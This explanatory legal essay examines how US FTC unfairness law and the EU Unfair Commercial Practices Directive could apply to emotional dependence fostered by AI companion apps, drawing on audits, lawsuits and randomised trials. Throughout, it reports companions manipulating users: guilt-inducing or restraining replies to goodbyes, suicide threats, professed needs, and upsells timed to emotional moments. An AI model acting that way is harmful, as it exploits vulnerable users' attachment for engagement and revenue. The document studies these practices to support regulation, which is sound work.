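# Applying unfair practices law to psychological harm from AI companions

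## AI companions and the two laws on unfair practices

An AI companion is a chatbot designed, marketed or commonly used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some users come to rely on one so much that they struggle to cut back, and the company that runs it may earn more when they fail. Two general consumer laws could apply to the business practices that encourage this reliance. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair and deceptive practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005 contains similar prohibitions. Neither law mentions chatbots or emotional harm, so a regulator who wants to treat such harm as the result of an unfair practice has to rely on tests that legislators wrote before the technology existed.

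### The apps and their users

Some companions are purpose-built apps, such as Character.ai, Replika and the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reports that each of these has millions of active users. People also turn to general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for comfort, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic designed its assistant for that. The paper uses a wider definition than the one above, counting any AI system that provides companionship, including robots and virtual pets, whatever its designer intended. The narrower definition, based on design and marketing, suits consumer law better because that law applies to what companies do. Common use is a weaker basis, since the company may never have sought it, though it will often know about it.

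The number of active AI companion apps rose from 16 in 2022 to at least 337 by July 2025, according to figures cited in *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The brief also cites a US survey in which 72% of teenagers had used a companion and 52% were regular users. The researchers found no exact figures for the UK or the EU.

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, from paid features such as image generation, and from advertising. The lab's researchers examined five apps marketed as companions: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Linky, Paradot and Replika give the user a score for the "relationship" with a character, and a higher score unlocks more features, including more "intimacy". All five companies acknowledge using data about their users for advertising.

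Each of these sources of income depends on the user staying, so the company has a motive to make leaving hard. The FTC has ordered seven chatbot companies to explain the link between engagement and revenue. A motive proves little by itself, but the AI Accountability Lab found companions that expressed hurt or confusion when a user said they were leaving, and that asked the user to justify it. The researchers infer from such designs that the companies meant to manipulate users, but concede that they could not confirm how well the designs work.

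### How a companion comes to fit its user

A companion starts from a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then train the model on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those picks, and adjusts the chatbot until its replies score well. If the raters liked warmth and agreement, the chatbot will be warm and agreeable with everybody, including a user who needs a blunt answer.

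The company adds a persona to the trained model, a set of written instructions that gives the character a name, a temperament and a relationship to the user. All five apps in the Dublin study let users customise this character heavily. Companies also add their own details. Paradot's profiles list a job and a home city, and Replika keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away.

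The app uses memory to tailor the persona to each user. It stores facts from earlier conversations (a divorce, a sister's name, a bad week at work) and adds the relevant ones to the text the model processes before its next reply. Every user gets the same model with different input text.

A company can measure engagement by counting messages, minutes, return visits and renewals, show different versions of the app to different users, and keep whichever version raises the count. It can also train the model to raise such a number. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce as a chatbot that its developers explicitly optimised for engagement. If replies that play on guilt keep people talking, a process that selects for long conversations will tend to select those replies, even if nobody decides to make users dependent.

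Adaptive behaviour is any change in what a model says to a user because of memory, inferred traits, feedback or retraining. Outsiders will find it hard to trace. The AI Accountability Lab found that all five companies mention using user data for training, but none discloses which language models it runs. Replika's terms stated in 2023 that the company trained and hosted its own models, but by March 2026 they referred to third-party models. The company that sells a companion may therefore not be the one that trained its model.

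### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or connection in a way that the user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other parts of life. The term is not a medical diagnosis, and neither law uses it. A regulator who uses it has to show both the difficulty of cutting back and the displacement, because the term would otherwise cover many people who are fine.

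Ordinary attachment lacks both. Someone who looks forward to an evening chat and would be sad to lose it is attached, much as people are attached to a pet or a radio programme. Heavy use is also different from dependence, since it refers only to hours spent. One person might spend three hours a day writing stories with a companion and easily drop the habit when a new job starts. Another might spend twenty minutes a day, but have stopped calling friends because the companion is easier, and have tried to quit and failed. Only the second person is dependent, but someone judging by time spent in the app would pick the first.

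An acute crisis, such as a suicidal episode or a delusion that the chatbot reinforces, can arise in a first conversation, without any dependence. Crisis and dependence can also occur together. Knox and colleagues mention suicides that intense relationships with companions allegedly helped to cause. But a crisis case depends on one person's history and on how the chatbot responded at one moment, whereas dependence builds up slowly across many users, and a regulator will usually see it as a difference in rates.

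Knox and colleagues count a person as harmed if that person is worse off overall than in a world without the companion, or in a world where the company had designed it more responsibly. A regulator who challenges a single practice needs the second comparison. Suppose a companion app with 2 million adult users sends them guilt-inducing messages when they try to leave. The company ran a three-month randomised test with 100,000 users in each group, and 2.0% of those who received the messages passed a threshold for emotional dependence, against 1.6% of those who did not. The case against the messages rests on the difference of 0.4 percentage points, or about 400 people in the group that received them, because 1.6% of users reached the threshold without the messages.

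### Unfairness under the FTC Act

Section 5 stands as section 45 in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. It declares "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" unlawful and directs the FTC to prevent them. The FTC set out what it meant by "unfair" in a letter to two senators in December 1980. In that policy statement the FTC accepted that consumer injury alone could make a practice unfair, but it added that not every injury would do so, and it laid down three tests. Congress wrote the tests into the statute in 1994, as subsection (n). The FTC has no authority to call a practice unfair unless it meets all three:

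1. The practice causes consumers a "substantial injury", or is "likely to cause" one.
2. Consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury on their own.
3. The injury is "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition".

The words "likely to cause" allow the FTC to act before an injury happens. The subsection does not define "substantial injury", and it neither includes nor excludes emotional harm. The FTC may use established public policy as evidence, but not as the primary basis for its decision. So even if many people believed that software should not imitate love, the FTC would still have to prove injury to act against a companion app.

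Deception is a separate theory under the same section. The Federal Reserve describes the two standards as independent, so a practice can be unfair, deceptive or both. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, on a point that is material, meaning likely to affect what they do about the product. The FTC does not have to prove injury separately, because it treats materiality and injury as "different names for the same concept", and none of the three elements requires weighing benefits. A company that advertised its companion as a proven cure for loneliness, with no proof, would risk a deception case. Guilt-inducing messages fit the theory less well, because they can work on people who believe nothing false. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post by a Replika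 user who wrote "I know this is an AI, a program" but still worried about what would become of the companion without its user. A regulator could hardly call that person deceived about the nature of the product, and would have to rely on unfairness instead.

### Unfairness under the UCPD

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) covers what traders do to consumers before, during and after a transaction, if it is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. The EU has since amended the definition of "product" to include digital services and digital content. A message that an AI companion sends to a paying subscriber can therefore be a commercial practice.

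The general clause in Article 5 sets two conditions. First, the practice must be contrary to professional diligence, the standard of skill and care reasonably expected of a trader in that field, judged by honest market practice or good faith. Second, it must materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer, or be likely to. A practice distorts behaviour in this sense when it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. Transactional decisions are those about buying, paying for, keeping or giving up a product, or about using a contractual right over it. They include decisions to do nothing, so a user who lets a subscription run on has made one.

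The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Courts use their judgement to decide how this consumer would typically react, and according to a recital to the directive, the test is not statistical. Article 5(3) replaces the average consumer with the average member of a particular group when a practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour and the trader could reasonably foresee this. The group must be identifiable and particularly vulnerable to the practice because of infirmity, age or credulity.

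Articles 6 to 9 describe two specific kinds of unfair practice. Misleading practices either deceive consumers (Article 6) or withhold material information that they need (Article 7). Aggressive practices use harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the consumer's freedom of choice (Article 8). Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without physical force or threats, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Article 9 lists what an authority must consider, including the timing and persistence of the practice and any disproportionate barriers to ending a contract. Both kinds of practice must also cause, or be likely to cause, the consumer to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made.

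The European Union's blacklist, Annex I, lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator does not have to assess their effects. The entries are narrow: one, for example, covers a trader's false claim to have signed a code of conduct. The entry closest to a guilt-inducing message forbids a trader to tell consumers explicitly that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they do not buy. That wording does not cover a chatbot that claims it will be lonely, so a regulator has to argue the case under the general clause or the articles on misleading and aggressive practices.

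### Injury in one law, decisions in the other

Section 5 requires the regulator to prove an injury, while the UCPD requires proof of a distorted economic decision or the likelihood of one. The invented app produced evidence of both. Besides the difference in dependence, the company's test showed that the share of users who kept a $15 monthly subscription was 1 percentage point higher among those who received the messages. An FTC lawyer who wants to challenge psychological harm would build the case on the 0.4 points of extra dependence. A European authority would start from the subscriptions and use the dependence mainly to explain why people kept paying.

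The European case is easier in some respects. Under Article 11 of the UCPD, a court or authority can order a trader to stop without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence, and the general clause has no separate step in which benefits to other consumers could defeat the claim. But the directive exists to protect consumers' economic interests, and it leaves rules on the health and safety of products to other laws. If a companion made its users miserable, even severely, but didn't change what they bought, paid for or kept, the UCPD would be a poor tool.

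The FTC enforces Section 5, and consumers cannot sue under it. The FTC can issue a complaint, hold a hearing and order a company to stop a practice, and the company can then ask a federal court of appeals to review the order. The UCPD works through the national law of each member state, and each state decides whether courts, administrative authorities or both hear complaints. Competitors may bring cases, as may other people or organisations that have a legitimate interest under national law. The directive applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, even if the trader is based elsewhere. All five companies in the Dublin study are based outside the EU, three in the United States, one in Singapore and one in Hong Kong.

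### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the UCPD with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), or DFA. The DFA would repeal the whole directive, re-enact the substance of its general clause, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and its blacklist, and add new rules on matters such as manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. A separate proposal from September 2026, the EU KIDS Act, deals with minors. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that chatbots could no longer play "human friends" to them.

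The DFA would be a regulation, so a single text would apply directly in every member state and replace 27 national versions. A directive binds companies only through the national laws that implement it. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) argues that the more important reason for the change is that the Commission wants to pursue some infringements itself and can enforce only rules that apply directly. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) finds many valuable ideas in the proposal but questions its scope, coherence and capacity to protect consumers effectively.

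The DFA is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions on it, and either may change the text. If adopted, it would apply only 12 months after entering into force. An authority that opens a case against a companion app in December 2026 therefore has to bring it under the national law that implements the UCPD.

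## Choosing the practice to challenge

Both laws forbid practices, so a regulator has to start from something the company did. "This app makes people dependent" describes a result without identifying which of the company's many design decisions broke the law, and that omission causes problems at every later step.

Causation is hard to prove when the challenged practice is the whole app, because the regulator has to compare users with people who never installed it, and lonely people may be more likely to install it. If the regulator challenges one kind of message instead, the company can withhold that message from some users and compare the results. A narrower challenge also means the company has to defend that kind of message specifically, rather than count all the comfort the app gives as a benefit. Finally, an order has to specify what engineers must change, and "stop causing dependence"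 is too vague to do that.

A language model writes most of a companion's replies, so the company may answer that it never chose the words. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told the Washington Post in 2024 that "you just can't account for every single possible thing" people say in chat (quoted in Chow, 2025, *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*). That is a fair answer to a complaint about one strange reply but a poor one to a complaint about a pattern, because the company writes the persona, sets the training goal, picks the version that users get and decides whether to leave it running. None of the three parts of the unfairness test requires that the company intended the harm.

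### Messages that resist a goodbye

The best-documented candidate is the message a companion sends when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. A language model played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, 1,200 in all, using a new account or a fresh conversation each time.

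In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. This is useful to a regulator because it means an app can offer companionship without manipulating users who want to leave. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges with a new user, which suggests that they are default behaviour. The audit can't show whether a company wrote them into the persona or the model learned them in training.

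The researchers then ran experiments on five of the tactics. In the first, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with a purpose-built companion, sent a goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of the five tactics. In another, 1,137 adults read a short farewell exchange from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows these results beside the audit's. Its first column of figures totals more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

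| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average seconds spent in the chat afterwards | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 | 46 |
| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect ("I exist solely for you") | 21% | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 20% | 55 | 60 |
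| Fear of missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell did, but not because people enjoyed it. Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent in response to the other tactics. Guilt did not explain the effect, which the researchers had partly expected because participants had only a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye, and in three-quarters of them the participant had repeated that they were leaving. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of chat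 as after fifteen.

The tactic that kept people engaged longest did not make them want significantly more to quit or to see the company sued, so a regulator who chose targets by counting complaints would tend to miss it.

These experiments are weaker evidence of harm. They measured how long participants stayed and how many messages they sent, but not dependence, and a paid participant who stays 82 seconds longer has lost very little. Users also don't always say goodbye. Farewells appeared in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. But they appeared in more than half of the longest conversations, so the practice probably reaches the heaviest users most often.

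*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), a later study in less controlled conditions, gives the full evaluation of the five apps in the Dublin study. A researcher playing the user told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!" Linky's companion asked why the user would do that. HiWaifu's reply was only slightly guilt-inducing and ended with the character walking away, and Paradot sent a picture of a blank face. Because the researcher sent each app only one such message, the test can show that these replies occur but not how often.

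Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 who were or had been in a romance with a chatbot, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. The study did not select people for having tried to leave, but several had. One decided to delete Replika after an exam, and the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. Another wanted to give up Kindroid but went back because the characters seemed so lifelike. A third tried to break up with a character on Character.AI, which replied by threatening suicide.

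That last case is the most alarming of the three and would be among the hardest to plead. Another user created the character, based on a mentally ill figure from a novel, so the company could say that it neither wrote nor wanted the threat. A regulator would do better to challenge the company's safeguards for failing to block suicide threats by characters on its platform. The FTC evidently expects this problem, since the resolution behind its study of AI companions covers how companies develop and approve characters, "whether company- or user-created".

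### Companions with needs of their own

Some companions express needs even when the user isn't trying to leave. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants said good morning to her companion and told it she loved it, it repeatedly asked whether she meant it. When another complained of being tired of studying, his companion said it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances of human-like presentation across the five apps they studied. The largest group, 61, implied that the character had feelings, desires or other inner states.

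A company can find and switch off a companion's farewell messages because they have a trigger. The companion's claims to need the user are harder to isolate because they occur throughout the conversation, and some users chose the character for them. The evidence on what users believe is also mixed. One participant told Chen and Hiniker that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but that her words still moved him. Another asked her companion whether it would find her if it came into the real world, and concluded from its answer that "he probably really did love me".

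### Paywalls and advertising

Rauh and colleagues logged 276 "dark patterns", meaning interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. Of these, 87 concerned how the apps present information, 100 concerned how they present choices, and 89 fit neither group. Making money was the main theme. Paradot told the user it was creating "memories" of their conversations, then showed a pitch to upgrade when the user clicked to see them. Four of the five apps were unclear about how to unsubscribe. The figures describe a new user's experience in November 2025, and some depend on judgement. The two annotators for each app disagreed on about one in eight of the 89 patterns in neither group, often over whether an ordinary advert counted as a dark pattern.

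The complaint about Replika, as Chow describes it, alleges that companions send blurred "romantic" images and that a user who clicks on one gets an offer of the premium version. It also alleges that companions suggest upgrading at emotionally or sexually charged moments. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said her companion would quarrel with her and block her, and winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. Possibly nobody planned this. Charging for intimacy is not unlawful in itself, so a regulator would have to challenge the timing, or the way the app hides the price until the user already wants what it is selling.

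Advertising for other products is a separate matter. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advert every time the user opens a chat, which is irritating but obviously an advert. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) argues that the law should ban undisclosed promotion that a companion slips into conversation in the voice of a friend, because a user who treats the exchange as a relationship has no reason to suspect a sales pitch. He concedes that the economic damage looks trivial in any one case, and bases his argument on the scale of the practice and its effect on conversation as a medium. This is a sound consumer case, but a weak one for a regulator concerned with psychological harm.

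### Marketing, safeguards and sudden changes

Companies explicitly advertise companions to lonely people. Rauh and colleagues quote app-store descriptions that offer "solace" and better mental well-being. According to the Replika complaint, some of the company's adverts target teenagers, although the app is supposed to be for adults. Kentucky's lawsuit against Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, cites chatbots based on characters from Paw Patrol and Sesame Street, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026).

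A regulator can plead a missing safeguard as an omission if it can name the precaution that the company failed to take, as Kentucky does. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), by lawyers at O'Melveny, describes the state's allegations that minors could easily get round the age checks and content filters, and that one child mentioned about 50 times that she intended to commit suicide, but the service neither alerted her parents nor directed her to help. These allegations concern acute crises more than dependence.

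Abrupt changes to a persona hurt people who are attached to it. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported something like grief when Replika removed erotic roleplay, and Figueroa mentions women in China who were distressed when a "boyfriend" app closed in 2023. But a company may change a persona because the old one was dangerous. A rule against such changes would discourage repairs that a regulator might order, so the better target is a change made without notice or one that breaks a promise.

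### How complainants have framed the conduct

Three advocacy groups, the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, filed the Replika complaint with the FTC in January 2025. Encode describes it as alleging both deceptive and unfair practices, but most of the detail concerns deception. The Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* lists adverts that promise therapeutic benefits without clinical proof, misstated research, and testimonials from people who do not exist. It also treats dependence as deception, on the grounds that human-like design deceives users into unhealthy attachments. That seems a mistake, since many attached users know they are talking to software. The groups would have a clearer case if they limited the deception claims to the adverts and challenged the design as unfair.

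The complaint is a petition asking the FTC to investigate, not a lawsuit. Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other groups asked for enforcement against Character.AI and Meta AI Studio. They again alleged both unfairness and deception, and also alleged the practising of medicine without a licence.

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies and its two founders in what Bloomberg Government calls the first state action against an AI chatbot. The complaint has five counts, under the state's consumer protection and data protection acts and other laws. It mostly pleads unfairness and deception together. For example, *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (Kentucky Lantern, 2026) quotes a request that the court bar "false, misleading, deceptive, and/or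 unfair acts or practices". *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*, a summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, uses "unfair" on its own for one allegation, the collection and exploitation of children's data. The clearest deception claims are that the company called the service safe for minors and failed to disclose that chatbots might assure children they were real. Kentucky seeks a permanent injunction, the company's profits and $2,000 for each wilful violation.

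Character.AI said it was reviewing the allegations. In a statement reproduced by Legal Reader, it called user safety its "highest priority" and said it had gone much further than the law requires by removing open-ended chat for users under 18 in the United States. Kentucky has since added to its case. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reported a new filing on 8 October. Four days later, the company announced that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) says the company will wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appears. An injunction would then have little left to govern. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the allegations in the material it reviewed in December.

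Florida has brought consumer protection claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had already added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave, in December 2025. In September 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That ruling decided where Florida could argue its case, not whether a chatbot's design can be unfair. Even a final judgment would interpret state law, though the FTC could borrow its reasoning.

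The FTC has moved more slowly. Bloomberg Government's May 2026 survey of enforcement lists an FTC inquiry into chatbots' effects on children but no FTC lawsuit against a companion company. An FTC case over emotional dependence would therefore probably have no direct precedent.

### Unfairness or deception

The same conduct can look strong under one theory and weak under the other. The table compares them for each candidate.

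| Candidate | As an unfair practice | As a deceptive practice |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that resist a goodbye | Strong if the company can switch them off and compare outcomes | Covers only false statements, such as promised news that does not exist |
| Professed needs | Hard to separate from a character the user chose | Possible where reasonable users believe the need is real; a clear AI notice weakens it |
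| Intimacy behind a paywall | Depends on whether the app times the offer to exploit attachment | Strong if the app hides the price or the limits |
| Advertising in conversation | Weak, because each user usually loses little | Strong if the company does not disclose the promotion |
| Marketing to lonely people or minors | Better for minors than for adults | Strong for unproven health claims and false assurances of safety |
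| Missing safeguards | Strong if the regulator can name an affordable precaution | Needs a claim that the safeguard existed, or a misleading silence about the risk |
| Abrupt persona changes | Weak if the company acted for safety | Needs a promise that the character would last |

Deception is usually the easier theory to prove, and the FTC has used it against simulated affection before. Chen and Hiniker cite its case against Match Group, a dating company that sent notices like "someone likes you" to bring people back or sell them subscriptions. Match became subject to a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation. The notices were plainly false about whether a real person was interested.

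The drawback of a deception case is that a company can often cure the deception by correcting the claim. It could withdraw the advert, or add a disclaimer that the companion has no feelings, and keep sending messages that make people feel guilty for leaving. If those messages cause the harm, the regulator needs a legal theory that covers the messages themselves. In the United States, that theory is unfairness. The nearest equivalent under the UCPD is the rule on aggressive practices, while the rule on misleading practices roughly corresponds to deception.

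### The invented app's practice in one sentence

The company behind the invented app withheld its guilt-inducing messages from 100,000 users. Their rate of emotional dependence was 0.4 percentage points lower than that of users who received the messages, and the share who kept a $15 monthly subscription was 1 point lower. If both differences held across all 2 million users, the messages would account for about 8,000 more dependent users and 20,000 more subscriptions, worth $300,000 a month.

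The test also answers the objection that the model, and not the company, chose the words. A company that can withhold the messages from 100,000 people can withhold them from everybody. A regulator could plead the practice like this:

> When an adult user signals that they want to end a conversation or leave the app, the company causes its companion to send messages that blame the user or portray the companion as hurt by their leaving. These messages make emotional dependence more likely.

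The sentence identifies who acts, what triggers the practice, what the messages contain and what effect they have. It leaves out "manipulative", which would start an argument about motive, and exact wording, because the model may phrase the message differently for each user. It also leaves out the "one more thing" message. Although that tactic held people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the company's test covered only guilt-inducing messages, and the regulator has no evidence that curiosity made anyone dependent. In the farewell study, the closest match to the challenged practice is emotional neglect, which appeared in about 8% of all replies from the five apps that used such tactics.

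The limits on content also protect replies that nobody should want to ban. A companion does not blame the user or claim to be hurt when it says "Goodnight, I enjoyed our chat" or asks a suicidal user to stay long enough to call a helpline. A European authority could keep most of the sentence but would have to change the ending to say that the messages lead users to keep paying for subscriptions they would otherwise have cancelled.

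## What studies show about harm and benefit

In randomised trials, chatbots that behaved as if they wanted a relationship made people somewhat more attached to them within a month, but researchers have not found that such chatbots worsen the average user's mental health. Talking to a companion can also briefly relieve loneliness. Researchers know much less about the effects over a year or more, or on the small number of people whom a companion affects most.

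None of these trials tested guilt-inducing messages for longer than one conversation, so the case against the invented app still depends on the company's own test. The wider research helps a regulator judge whether the test's result is plausible and which objections the company could raise.

### Trials that compare one chatbot with another

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or the person's own choice). Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so any later difference between them probably comes from the mode or topic. Questionnaires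 covered loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

The differences between groups were small. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people in both voice groups ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. On a scale from 1 to 5, dependence was 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice and 0.07 points lower with the neutral one. People who were given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4), but slightly less dependent (by 0.06 points). So the conversations most like those with a companion did not produce the most dependence.

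The adjustment for time is a problem, though, because people talked with the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 minutes for text. If an engaging design creates dependence by keeping people in the conversation, an analysis that holds time constant removes that effect from the result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, and so did contact with other people, but the researchers concede that holidays or the season could explain both.

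The trial's most worrying figures are correlations. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, saw less of other people and scored higher on dependence (a coefficient of 0.10) and problematic use. The paper presents this under a heading in which daily use "impacts" loneliness, but nobody was randomly assigned to use the chatbot heavily, and those who did may have become lonelier anyway. If a regulator cited this as an experimental finding, the company's expert would quickly spot the mistake. The range of use was also narrow, with even the heaviest user averaging less than 28 minutes a day.

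Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested more directly whether a chatbot's manner creates attachment. They adjusted the internal calculations of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make its replies warmer or colder. The five resulting versions ranged from avoiding any relationship with the user to pursuing one by simulating emotion and confiding in them. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional topics or politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

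On scales from 0 to 100, people who used the warmer, relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people who used the colder versions. They also scored 10 points higher on feeling understood and 6 points higher on intending to seek AI companionship in future. People at first rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level. Giving the model access to a person's earlier chats mostly made no difference.

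The researchers then looked for people who grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. They treated this pattern, which 23% of participants showed, as a sign of dependency. One more person showed it for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. This "number needed to harm" was 11 when relationship-seeking models were combined with emotional topics.

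Those effects are large if the pattern amounts to dependence, which is doubtful. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, and some of it may have been ordinary regret that the study was over. The classification also leaves out whether participants tried to cut back or stopped seeing friends. In the invented app's test, the number needed to harm is 250 (1 divided by 0.004). That effect looks far milder, but the company's threshold includes only about 2% of users, while Kirk and colleagues' pattern includes nearly a quarter.

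After a month, relationship-seeking models had an estimated effect on emotional health of 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, and by convention an effect of 0.2 is small. The result is good evidence against any sizeable effect on the average person over four weeks, although the average could hide harm to a minority. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had chatted only once, while the politics group had improved. The comparison with people who had chatted only once was not randomised. If it holds, the emotional conversations failed to improve emotional health rather than harming it.

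*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial than Fang and colleagues', in which 1,364 US adults were assigned to a chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Over three weeks, participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal decisions. Those with the affirming chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations). They did not spend less time with other people, and their mood was no worse.

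The researchers had registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and they chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise. The trial studied advice from a chatbot that kept no memory of earlier conversations. Still, it compares two designs of the same product, which is the comparison needed in a case against a single practice. The result does not show that the affirming chatbot was worse than having no chatbot.

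### Taking AI away, or replacing it with a game

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants, half for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the break ended. That group also reported more in-person contact. Their emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

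This is the best evidence that AI use can make people lonelier, but it has weaknesses. In the two-week group, 86% of participants finished the study, against 74% of the comparison group. Everyone also knew which group they were in. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone badly dependent on it.

The result complicates a case against companions in particular. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the break they asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have got from the chatbot. If a chatbot used for tasks like recipes and work emails can make people lonelier by replacing such small exchanges, a companion user's loneliness may come partly from AI use in general and less from the companion's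 emotional manner.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks of either Replika, a companion app, or word games. Using Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. Replika's makers could cite this result, but three weeks may be too short for a companion to change someone's friendships.

### Studies of people who chose a companion

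In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed real companion users for much longer than the trials did. They surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI in the United States and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Intensive users tended to remain so, and sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing. The link was weak. Each additional standard deviation of intensity at the start was associated, through continued use, with wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

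Time spent with other people accounted for much of the link between later use and wellbeing. Heavier users spent less time with others, and people who spent less time with others felt worse. But the researchers measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so they cannot tell which came first. Someone who lost friends during the year might have turned to a chatbot as a result. The study also lost 63% of its participants, and intensive users were less likely to return, so it may have missed the people with the worst problems. Of the 439 who came back, 108 had stopped using chatbots, so many people do manage to quit.

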